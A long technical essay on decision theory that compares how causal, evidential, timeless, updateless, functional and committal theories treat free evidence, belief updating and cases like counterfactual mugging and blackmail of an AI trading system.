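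The proof is short because UDT 1.1 settles everything in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. Realistic agents cannot work out all their future choices in advance, so they have to trust themselves on more general grounds. UDT 1.0 is closer to their situation, but proofs for it need stronger assumptions. One proof assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act in that policy, considered on its own, also looks at least as good as the agent's own act. This rules out traps like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues are unhappy with this assumption because it more or less assumes that the agent trusts its own decisions.

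Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces that assumption with more specific ones:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further modification.
- Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to do so and then giving the new response anyway.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which acts this will lead to.
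- A response that looks best when considered alone is still best when combined with the agent's best unmodified response to the other observation.
- The agent expects its own choice of the best response to be worth at least as much as the best response it can now identify.

The argument is then that the most the agent can do by rewriting itself is force its later self to give the best response. It already expects its later self to choose a response at least that good without being forced, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

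Demski and colleagues describe their results as "mathematical sketches" and call the restrictions on self-modification severe. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The proof also relies on the agent's ability to reason about its own probabilities, which no real agent could do without limit.

The fairness assumption also excludes many cases, including the billionaire in the toxin puzzle, who pays the woman for intending to drink the toxin whether or not she drinks it, and a demon who rewards beliefs. The theorems do not guarantee that an agent will keep its rule when another would do equally well, because an agent that does not strictly prefer to change may still be indifferent.

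The theorems also use the agent's own prior to evaluate every policy. An updateless agent with a badly wrong prior would therefore satisfy them as easily as one with a sensible prior, and would have no more reason to rewrite itself.

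## Declining evidence, declining to believe it, and declining to act on it

People often describe an agent that keeps to its earlier policy as "refusing to update", but the phrase can mean three things. The traveller from the desert could shut his eyes during the ride, so he never learns whether he has reached town. He could open them, see the cash machine, and still think he is as likely as before to die in the desert. Or he could accept that he is safe and pay the driver anyway. Only the traveller who pays while knowing he is safe is updateless. The best-known arguments for learning from evidence are aimed at the first two.

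### Refusing to look

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected value never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain that an observation is "free" if making it takes no money or time and means missing no opportunities. Making the observation must also not change anything that the success of the agent's acts depends on.

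Suppose that exactly one of several possible results E will come up, and let V(a | E) be the expected value of act a once the agent has updated on E. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act for all the results, so the best it can expect is

max over a of Σ P(E) × V(a | E).

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, and expects

Σ P(E) × (max over a of V(a | E)).

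The second agent takes the best act for each result, so it does at least as well under each result as the first agent, whatever act the first picks. Its total is therefore at least as large. The totals are equal if one act is best whatever the result, in which case the observation makes no difference.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet on the racehorse Red Rum, which gains $1 if he wins and loses $1 if he does not. Suppose he wins 60% of his races, and a tipster correctly forecasts 80% of his wins and 80% of his losses. In 100 races, a gambler can expect the following.

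| | Red Rum wins | Red Rum loses | Gain from betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipster forecasts a win | 48 | 8 | $40 |
| Tipster forecasts a loss | 12 | 32 | −$20 |

Without the tips, the gambler should bet on every race and expects to gain $20. With them, she should bet only when the tipster forecasts a win, and expects to gain $40. The tips will make her miss 12 winners, but they are still worth 20 cents a race on average. If the tipster were right only 55% of the time, the tips would be worth nothing, because she should bet whatever he said.

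*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence the agent is unsure about. The result still requires the agent to respond sensibly to what it learns. A gambler who knew she would misread the tips and bet only when the tipster forecast a loss would expect to lose $20, so she should avoid hearing them.

### When looking first is a mistake

In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler reports the common view that learning has a hidden drawback in every apparent exception to Good's result. This view fits some cases well. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts an example from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele about someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She could read a plot summary first, but the drawback is that she would then know who the villain is and no longer enjoy the novel.

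Other exceptions arise because people react to what an agent knows. In Schelling's example, the buyer of a house makes a bet that stops him from paying more than $16,000, and the seller gives in after reading the document that records it. If the buyer knew that this seller never reads such documents, he would gain nothing from the bet and would not make it, and they might settle at $18,000. Reading the document therefore costs the seller $2,000, even though it is accurate and takes a minute to read. Good's proof does not apply because it assumes that looking at the evidence does not change the situation the agent will face.

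A predictor can produce the same effect with information that has no bearing on the choice. In one of Schwarz's cases, someone must take either a black or a white box, and may first check whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor foresaw that she would check, the predictor put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise the predictor put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The chooser initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she follows causal decision theory (CDT) and doesn't check, she will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 by her initial probabilities. If she does check, she will conclude, whatever the weather, that the predictor foresaw it, and she will take the black box, which is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 by those same probabilities.

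Good also assumed that an observation tells the agent exactly which of several mutually exclusive results has come up. Ahmed and Salow question this with an example from Timothy Williamson, an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position only to the true one and its two neighbours. The agent can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, and can bet on even on the same terms. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so she does better not to look and not to bet.

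This example works only if she cannot tell exactly what her evidence is. Otherwise she could work out that the middle position must be the true one. Some philosophers deny that anyone could be in this situation. Ahmed and Salow do not settle this dispute, but point out that Good's advice is not a platitude if it depends on a contested account of perception.

### Caution as a reason for not looking

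The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes ordinary expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational agent may give more weight to a gamble's bad outcomes than expected value does. In her theory, the agent values a gamble by starting with the worst possible outcome and adding each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability, so that an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only one quarter.

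Ahmed and Salow discuss a lottery of a kind that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. The organisers will draw a number from 1 to 100. The agent can take a certain $1 million or a gamble that pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on any higher number. Suppose, for illustration, that she squares probabilities and that $1 million is worth 1 to her and $5 million is worth 2. The gamble is then worth

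0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901,

which is slightly less than 1, so she prefers the certain million.

Someone now offers to tell her, for free, whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay $1 million. If it is 11 or below, the gamble offers ten chances in eleven of $5 million, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will switch to it. If she listens before choosing, she therefore ends up with the gamble she had rejected, so she should be willing to pay a little not to be told. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer values the gamble at 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 and would take it from the start.

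Some philosophers conclude that this kind of caution is irrational because it can lead people to avoid free evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that evidence can mislead, and that a cautious agent may reasonably judge this risk differently from an ordinary maximizer. Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that the risk of being misled can outweigh the benefit of gathering evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further, arguing that if her kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the aim is to form accurate beliefs.

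The agent in the lottery has reason to avoid the news only if hearing it will change her choice. A resolute agent could listen and still take the certain million. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that their counterexample assumes sophisticated choice, which McClennen rejects.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can have a reason to avoid information even if it has no special dislike of risk. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) describes Mary, an EDT agent who must bet on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is sure the Yankees win 90% of the time.

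| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Without further information, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 to her, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win.

If the predictor tells her that she will win, backing the Yankees would bring $1 and backing the Red Sox $2. If he tells her that she will lose, backing the Yankees would cost $2 and backing the Red Sox only $1. Either way, she backs the Red Sox, the weaker team. In Meacham's ten-game version, she can expect to lose $7, whereas someone who always backed the Yankees would expect to win $7. Before a game, she should be willing to pay up to $1.40 for the predictor to say nothing.

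According to Arntzenius, a CDT agent keeps backing the Yankees, since nothing the predictor tells her affects who wins. He assumes she has no opinion yet about which bet she will make. If she were already certain she would back the Yankees, and heard she would lose, she would infer that the Red Sox were going to win and want to switch. If she switched, she would win, and the prediction would be false. Meacham avoids such contradictions by letting people bet only if their dispositions allow the predictor to be right.

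Good's proof does not apply to Mary's case because it requires the probability of each result to stay the same whatever she does. She has a 90% chance of hearing that she will win if she is going to back the Yankees, and 10% if she is going to back the Red Sox. Either announcement makes the Red Sox bet look $1 better, but this does not make it the better bet overall, because her choice also affects how likely she is to hear that she will win.

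Some people doubt that CDT agents are rational because they predictably end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius offers the baseball case in reply, since there EDT agents predictably end up poorer. He also argues against EDT with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what is in the boxes after choosing but before collecting the money. EDT favours one box beforehand, yet she can foresee that once she looks, she will wish she had taken both. Arntzenius thinks a rational agent should not be able to foresee that merely learning something will reverse her preferences. If a friend shared her goals and initial beliefs but knew more, she ought to take his advice, and her better-informed later self should be at least as good an adviser. The baseball bets break this rule too, since Mary knows beforehand that her later self will advise her badly. Meacham points out that she could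 avoid the loss by binding herself to back the Yankees before she hears anything. Arntzenius says she would do better to ignore the announcements, but that an EDT agent cannot. Ignoring them in this sense only means keeping them from changing her bet, so she could still listen to them and believe them.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, distinguish cases like this from mere avoidance of bad news. In one of their cases, Newcomb's experimenters will show an EDT agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, so the predictor will probably have left the opaque box empty. She pays the dollar because she will take only the opaque box if she stays ignorant.

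In the other case, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green, with red 90% likely after tails and 10% likely after heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red, and the kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

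If John does not pay, seeing red makes him 90% confident that the kidnappers will torture him. If he does pay, the flash may be rigged and so be weaker evidence about the coin, which puts his confidence between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, even though he has no later decision to protect and paying cannot change the coin. This calculation depends on a disputed account of how to reason when you don't know which round you are in. If that account is correct, John would be paying only to feel less afraid, whereas paying the dollar in the Newcomb case at least protects a useful plan.

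### Refusing to believe

Suppose an agent looks at the evidence but does not change its probabilities as conditionalization requires. David Lewis devised an argument against this, which Paul Teller published in 1973. It uses a "diachronic Dutch book", a series of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss.

Say that a woman thinks frost tonight is 50% likely, and that if there is frost, her team's match is 80% likely to be cancelled. But she plans to be only 60% confident of a cancellation if she sees frost in the morning. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three transactions:

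1. Tonight he sells her, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if the match is cancelled. He will refund the price if there is no frost.
2. He also makes an even bet with her, under which she wins $10 if there is frost and loses $10 if there is none.
3. If there is frost, he offers her $60 for the ticket in the morning.

Each of these is fair by the probabilities she holds at the time, so she has no objection to any of them. Together they cost her $10 whatever the weather.

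| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | −$80 | $0 |
| Bet on frost | +$10 | −$10 |
| Selling the ticket back | +$60 | No sale |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

With a $100 ticket, she loses $100 times the probability of frost times the gap between the confidence she should have and the confidence she plans to have. Here that is $100 × 0.5 × 0.2, or $10. If she planned to be too confident, the bookmaker would reverse the transactions. He doesn't need to know anything about the weather or the match that she doesn't.

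Few people will ever meet such a bookmaker, and a woman who saw the series coming could turn down the first two transactions. Defenders of the argument are more interested in what her willingness to accept each one reveals. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz, 2025) bases a similar argument on the premise that an ideally rational agent who cared only about money would not knowingly enter into avoidable transactions that were sure to lose money. If an agent with coherent goals does enter into them, and each transaction maximizes expected value given its beliefs at the time, the fault must lie in the beliefs.

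Schwarz uses this reasoning to defend people who *keep* their beliefs. He imagines a man who builds a machine to make a perfect copy of him at his kitchen table. On Monday the man is sure that he once went to school, and pays 90 cents for a deal that returns $1 if he did. By Saturday the copy exists and has the same apparent memories. If the man matches his beliefs to his present evidence, he will think it only 50% likely that he is the original, and will sell the deal for 60 cents. He loses 30 cents even though he learned nothing he hadn't expected on Monday. Schwarz concludes that he should stay confident. It can therefore be a mistake to change a belief without relevant news, as well as to ignore such news when it comes.

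Hilary Greaves and David Wallace defended conditionalization in 2006 without using bets. They judged a rule for revising beliefs by how accurate its results would be, as estimated from the agent's prior. One measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a person's probability for a claim and the truth, with truth counting as 1 and falsehood as 0. If the woman sees frost and is x confident of a cancellation, her expected inaccuracy, by the probabilities she held the night before, is

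0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x².

If a person's evidence makes a claim 80% likely, her expected squared error is 0.16 if she is 80% confident in it, and 0.20 if she is either 60% or 100% confident. No other level of confidence does better than 80%. The result covers every measure of accuracy on which a person always expects her own probabilities to be the most accurate.

This argument closely resembles Good's. In both, the agent picks the response that its prior ranks best for each possible observation, but here the response is a belief. Greaves and Wallace therefore defend updating as the best *policy* for belief, judged before the observation is made.

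### A bad plan and a good disposition

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditionalization is not the best plan for belief. People naturally judge a plan by what they can expect to happen if they carry it out. Someone who carries out a plan to believe H on learning E will have learned E and will believe H. If either fact bears on whether H is true, a good plan should take it into account, but conditionalizing on E alone does not.

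In Horowitz's example, she is choosing a pet for her son from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. She likes it when you are right, and is uncannily good at matching her choices to your beliefs. She will pick the red salamander if you believe the pet is red, pick the spotted one if you believe it is spotted, and toss a coin if you remain neutral. You then learn that the pet is a salamander. It seems rational to be 50% confident that it is red. By the squared measure, this has an inaccuracy of 0.25 however the coin lands. A plan to become certain that it is red has an inaccuracy of 0, because your certainty would make it true.

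Horowitz thinks that the plan to be certain is better, but that the belief it leads to is still irrational. She therefore defends conditionalization as a *disposition*, which an observer can assess without taking the point of view of someone planning ahead. Suppose Connie and Donnie both think that if a pet is a lizard, it is green. On learning that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident that it is green and Donnie that it is blue. Connie's disposition is better because she responds to what she has learned in a way that makes sense given what she already believed. A third person, Super-Connie, also takes into account facts about her own response that she has not learned, and so ends up more accurate than Connie. Horowitz does not count this in Super-Connie's favour, because rationality does not require people to respond to more than they have learned.

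People may also fail to carry out their plans. Horowitz discusses Miriam Schoenfield's 2015 example of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Paris, then sees from the altimeter that she may be short of oxygen, which causes subtle mistakes in reasoning. If her calculation was correct, the altitude has no bearing on whether she has enough fuel, and a perfect conditionalizer would stay confident. But a pilot who *tries* to conditionalize in thin air may get it badly wrong. Schoenfield suggests that the best plan to make is to suspend judgement about any calculation done at that height. Like the ropes around Ulysses, this plan protects the pilot from reasoning she has cause to distrust, whereas the traveller who reaches town has no such cause to distrust his.

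### Whether anyone can withhold belief at will

Even if the traveller would benefit from staying unsure that he was safe, he could not stay unsure just by deciding to. Kavka's point about bribes applies here too. The benefit would give him a motive to doubt that he was safe but no evidence for that doubt, and he can see the cash machine right in front of him.

An agent could try to influence his beliefs indirectly. Isaacs and Levinstein mention a pill that makes people think everything is fantastic, and agree with Arif Ahmed that taking it would be foolish and that EDT does not recommend it. Someone deciding whether to take it can see that people who do are no better off in the ways they come to think they are. Schwarz describes a more elaborate method, in which a man who fears that a lump in his neck is cancer has 100 copies of himself made, all with harmless cysts. If he matched his beliefs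 to his present evidence, he would conclude that he was probably one of the copies and that his own lump was harmless. Schwarz considers this an indefensible way to form beliefs, even if it might comfort the man.

Such methods would also be a clumsy way to keep a promise, because a false belief affects every choice that depends on it, while a decision to pay the driver affects only the payment. A traveller who doubted that he had left the desert might ration his water and refuse to sleep.

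### Refusing to act

Finally, an agent can accept the evidence and still carry out its earlier policy. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it only compares choosing before an observation with choosing freely after it. As Schwarz notes, the proof assumes that the agent will update and then maximize expected value by its new probabilities. The theorem therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether a rational agent must choose that way.

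In ordinary cases, the dispute makes no difference to what anyone does. Before the race, the gambler could list all her policies for using the tip: always bet, never bet, bet only on a forecast of a win, or bet only on a forecast of a loss. By her prior, the best is to bet only on a forecast of a win, which is also what she would choose after updating. An updateless gambler and an ordinary one place the same bets. If a policy f assigns the act f(E) to each result E, its value is

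Σ P(E) × V(f(E) | E),

and the agent can maximize the total by choosing the best act for each result separately.

Choosing the best act for each result may not give the best policy if the policy affects how likely the results are. Once the traveller is in town, he is better off by the fare if he keeps the money. But if the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, the traveller has a 99% chance of reaching town with a policy of paying and a 1% chance with a policy of keeping the money, so by his prior the policy of paying is worth far more. Good's proof assumes that P(E) is the same for every act, so it does not cover the traveller's choice between the two policies.

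In place of Good's advice, Ahmed and Salow recommend a principle that fits an updateless agent better, which is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so for free. This can never make an agent worse off by its own standards, since the agent may still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is. The principle requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently, so it holds for the cautious agent in the lottery, who can settle on the certain million whether or not the number is above 11. An agent that learns the answer and then chooses afresh also makes its act depend on the answer, but it may not follow the plan it would have chosen beforehand.

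An updateless agent therefore has less reason to avoid evidence than Mary does. It can listen to the baseball predictor and back the Yankees anyway. It would still have to avoid information if other people reacted just to its having looked, as in the house buyer example.

The Dutch book argument does not settle the matter either, because it counts against the woman's way of revising beliefs only if she acts on her current beliefs each time. She loses $10 because she acts on one set of probabilities at night and another in the morning. If she instead used her prior to choose a policy for the whole series of bets, she would compare each policy with refusing every bet, which is worth $0. A policy that is certain to lose $10 is worth −$10 whatever her probabilities, so she would never choose it. She would be safe from the bookmaker even if her beliefs in the morning were badly wrong, because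 she would not be acting on them. Schwarz's version of the premise includes acting on current beliefs, since he treats maximizing expected value at each step as beyond criticism.

Someone who conditionalizes and maximizes expected value at each step also escapes this Dutch book, so it cannot show which of the two ways of choosing is right. A critic who thinks the traveller should keep his $1,000 needs the further premise that only outcomes still open when the traveller acts can count for or against paying. McClennen rejected this premise, which is part of separability, and the main decision theories disagree about it.

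## What the main decision theories say once the evidence is in

Once the traveller is in town, he knows he is safe, and the main decision theories differ on whether he should still pay the driver the $1,000. They differ on what he should calculate and on whether he should first update on having arrived. The desert case alone is not enough to distinguish them, because a theory on which he should pay the driver may still imply that he should refuse a more unusual demand for money.

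### Four cases, before and after the news

In the desert case, suppose the traveller's life is again worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. A contrary agent could falsify any prediction by taking both boxes when it sees the million and only one when it doesn't. Meacham bars such agents from playing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, instead limit the prediction to what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that would take both boxes expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that would take only the million expects 0.99 × $1,000,000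 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, since it can still take the thousand if the other box is empty.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a harsher case. Omega, a being whose honesty and powers of prediction the agent does not doubt, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent was someone who would pay $100 on tails. Before the toss, being a payer is worth

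0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being a non-payer is worth nothing. Nesov closes off the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, and it hears of the deal only after the toss, so it had no opportunity to sign a contract in advance. A traveller who pays in town has at least had his ride. An agent that pays Omega has had nothing and never will.

One reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. A lottery has two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. While a man is out, his friend buys one of them for him with his own $100. The ticket loses, and the friend asks for the $100 back. Readers who replied thought the man should pay, but noted that friendship could explain this. Nesov's case also requires that the friend would have withheld the winnings from a man unwilling to repay him, and it is unclear whether he would have.

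The last case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). An AI system has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if sure that the system would pay. The system therefore loses $100 million if it would pay and nothing if it would refuse.

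| Case | Best policy: value now | Other act: value now | Best policy: value by the prior | Other policy: value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert: pay, or keep the fare | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| Transparent boxes, million visible: take one, or both | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Mugging after tails: pay, or keep $100 | −$100 | $0 | $4,950 | $0 |
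| Blackmail, virus released: refuse, or pay | −$150 million | −$100 million | $0 | −$100 million |

In every row the act that is better now belongs to the policy that was worse beforehand.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both have the agent update on its observation, o, before it compares acts. CDT maximizes

U(a | o) = Σ P(if a were done, s would hold | o) × u(a, s),

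and EDT maximizes

V(a | o) = Σ P(s | a and o) × u(a, s).

Once o includes the traveller's arrival in town, his survival is certain in both sums, so both theories have him keep the fare. For the same reason, they have the agent take both boxes when it can see the million, keep the $100 after tails, and pay the blackmailer once the virus is out. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this as dynamic inconsistency, since followers of either theory would see the value of agreeing to Omega's deal if asked beforehand.

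The two theories disagree when the observation leaves something important unknown, and EDT can then do worse than CDT. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the trading system has heard rumours of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and gives them a probability of 0.4%. The researcher has found out the truth and will ask for $100 million in just two situations: there is no scandal and the system would pay on receiving the request, or there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The researcher explains this in the request. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot undo a scandal.

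Judged by the prior probabilities, an agent that would refuse does far better than one that would pay. It expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An agent that would pay expects to lose that $0.6 million too, because paying does nothing about a real scandal. It also pays $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, which brings its expected loss to $100.2 million. An EDT agent that foresaw the scheme would choose to bind itself to refuse.

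### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) has the agent choose as though it were settling the output of the algorithm it runs. The quantity can be written as

T(a | o) = Σ P(if my algorithm returned a on o, w would be the case | o) × u(w),

where w runs over complete ways things might go. The agent still updates on o. But it allows that if its algorithm had a different output, the past might have gone differently wherever somebody had predicted that output.

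Arbital applies this reasoning to the traveller in town. He reasons that if his algorithm returned "refuse to pay", he would have died in the desert. If the driver never makes mistakes, refusing is therefore worth $0 and paying is worth $999,000, even though he can see the cash machine as he calculates. Arbital notes that the transparent boxes have a similar structure, so the same reasoning favours leaving the thousand. It also favours refusing the blackmailer, who would never have released the virus against an algorithm that refuses.

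The mugging is different because nobody's prediction affected the coin. If the agent has updated on tails, it gives no weight to the possibility in which its willingness to pay earns $10,000, and no output of its algorithm could have made the coin land heads. On this reading it keeps the $100. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* instead calls TDT's answer undefined. It adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if Omega will keep repeating the offer, but a CDT agent would apparently pay then too, to improve its chances in the next round.

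### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai removed the updating step. His blog post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) did not yet use the name "updateless", as Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* points out. It describes a program S that receives an input X, containing everything the agent remembers and perceives, and must return an output Y. The agent models the world as a collection of other programs, some of which run S or depend on what S would return. It then picks the Y that maximizes

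Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of those programs, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y on input X. The input determines which question the agent is answering. It doesn't lead the agent to strike out histories that are inconsistent with what it has seen.

For the mugging, suppose the agent starts with $100. Returning "pay" on tails leaves it with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. Returning "keep" leaves it with $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950, and since the agent calculates it with the original probability of heads, hearing about tails changes nothing. Omega need not be a perfect predictor. If it is right with probability q about payers and non-payers alike, paying is best when

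0.5 × (2q − 1) × $10,000 > 0.5 × $100,

or whenever q is above 50.5%.

An agent that refuses to update usually still takes evidence into account, as another of Dai's examples shows. An agent watches someone draw balls without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white, and must state the probability of red before each draw. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, which is also what conditionalization gives. The updateless agent also gives 4/9, because S receives the input "one red so far" only in histories that began with a red ball. Its answer to that input makes no difference in any other history, so it can leave those out of the calculation without setting their probability to zero. In the mugging, the agent can't leave out the history where the coin lands heads, because its answer to "tails" affects what Omega does after heads.

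The rule described so far is UDT 1.0. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes UDT 1.1, which picks a complete policy, as choosing the input-output mapping f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent carries out f. This calculation takes no input at all. The agent can do it once, remember the winning mapping, and look up its answer to whatever happens. In the four cases, both versions have the agent pay the driver, take one box, pay Omega and refuse the blackmailer.

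All of these answers depend on the prior. Readers of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet one of the two and gives No-mega probability p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is best only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent that gave No-mega a higher prior probability than this would refuse Omega even after meeting it. One reader found this absurd, since the agent now knows which being it has met. Another answered that people have no particular reason to expect No-mega, and that Omega's known presence is part of Nesov's puzzle.

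It is also unclear how an agent could calculate what would follow if its own program returned Y, when the program will in fact return something else. Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt, in which the agent lists the outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that some policy leads to the best one. If it finds none, it moves down the list. In the blackmail case, it can prove that it loses nothing if its algorithm refuses, so it refuses. But in logic a false assumption implies everything. Given a trivial program that always returns "low", the procedure can prove that the program never returns "medium", and therefore also that if the program returns "medium", the best outcome follows. Soares and Fallenstein report that the procedure avoids this error when it evaluates itself, but they doubt that proof is the right way to understand such hypotheses.

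### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) combines the updateless approach with TDT's idea of controlling an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues express it as maximizing

Σ P(w | do(my decision rule = f)) × u(w).

Here "do" means intervening to set the rule to f, then working out what else changes. FDT treats the rule as an abstract function, so setting it changes every copy and every accurate prediction of the agent. The formula contains no observation, and FDT gives the same four verdicts as Dai's theory. MacDermott and colleagues simplify FDT slightly by having the agent choose the whole rule at once. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent chooses only the rule's output for the current observation. MacDermott and colleagues also say FDT and Dai's theory are hard to compare because nobody has fully defined either.

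They also raise a practical problem for FDT. Nobody has said, even in principle, what an agent should observe to find out how the world would differ if an abstract function had a different output. In contrast, an agent could in principle learn what an act causes by running a randomised trial on similar agents, and what it is evidence for by watching what such agents do and how they fare.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a review, objects to functional decision theory's verdicts. The reviewer argues that when the boxes are transparent, taking both is rational because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who take both leave with only $1,000 and most who irrationally take one leave with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute these outcomes. In the reviewer's account, they reject the conclusion because they judge the rationality of a pattern of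 behaviour by how good the pattern is for the agent, whereas their opponents judge the rationality of each choice by what it can still achieve.

### Meacham's committal decision theory

Meacham arrived at a similar rule from within academic philosophy. His *committal decision theory* ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem, by the probabilities and values the agent started with:

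C(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w).

Here S is a strategy, iu(w) is the agent's initial value for w, and ic(w : S) is a weight based on its initial probabilities. The theory is evidential if the weight is the probability of w given S, and causal if it is the probability that w would come about if the agent followed S. The agent then does what the top-ranked strategy prescribes for its present situation. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do at the start, even if it never made a plan or had any willpower.

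Meacham leaves open which initial probabilities to use. They might be the first ones the agent ever held, or the ones it ought to have if it had no evidence. For agents that no longer know what they first believed, he also describes a variant that averages over their guesses and uses their current values.

Someone might object that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current probabilities. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected value after updating, the objection assumes its own conclusion. He adds that the agent doesn't ignore what it has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for agents with different current beliefs. That is true, but the objection is about how strategies are ranked, and new evidence never changes that ranking.

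The evidential version gives the same answers as Dai's theory in all four cases, provided that the agent's initial probabilities resemble those in the table. The causal version's answer depends on when the predictor acted. If she acted before the agent existed, no strategy of the agent's could have caused her to fill the box, so the causal version recommends taking both boxes. Meacham also admits that his theory has awkward results elsewhere, such as recommending that the alcoholic in his earlier example go to the bar even though she expects to drink there.

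### The verdicts side by side

The table shows what an agent does at the moment described, both when it had no earlier chance to bind itself and when it had one before anyone predicted its behaviour.

| Theory | Desert, in town | Transparent boxes, million visible | Mugging, after tails | Blackmail, virus released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, no chance to bind | Keeps the fare | Takes both | Keeps $100 | Pays |
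| CDT, early chance to bind | Pays | Takes one | Pays | Refuses |
| EDT, no chance to bind | Keeps the fare | Takes both | Keeps $100 | Pays |
| EDT, early chance to bind | Pays | Takes one | Pays | Refuses |
| TDT, no chance to bind | Pays | Takes one | Keeps $100 (disputed) | Refuses |
| TDT, early chance to bind | Pays | Takes one | Pays | Refuses |
| UDT, either way | Pays | Takes one | Pays | Refuses |
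| FDT, either way | Pays | Takes one | Pays | Refuses |
| Committal (evidential), either way | Pays | Takes one | Pays | Refuses |

A bound agent that refuses the blackmailer will in practice never see the virus, so that entry describes what it would do.

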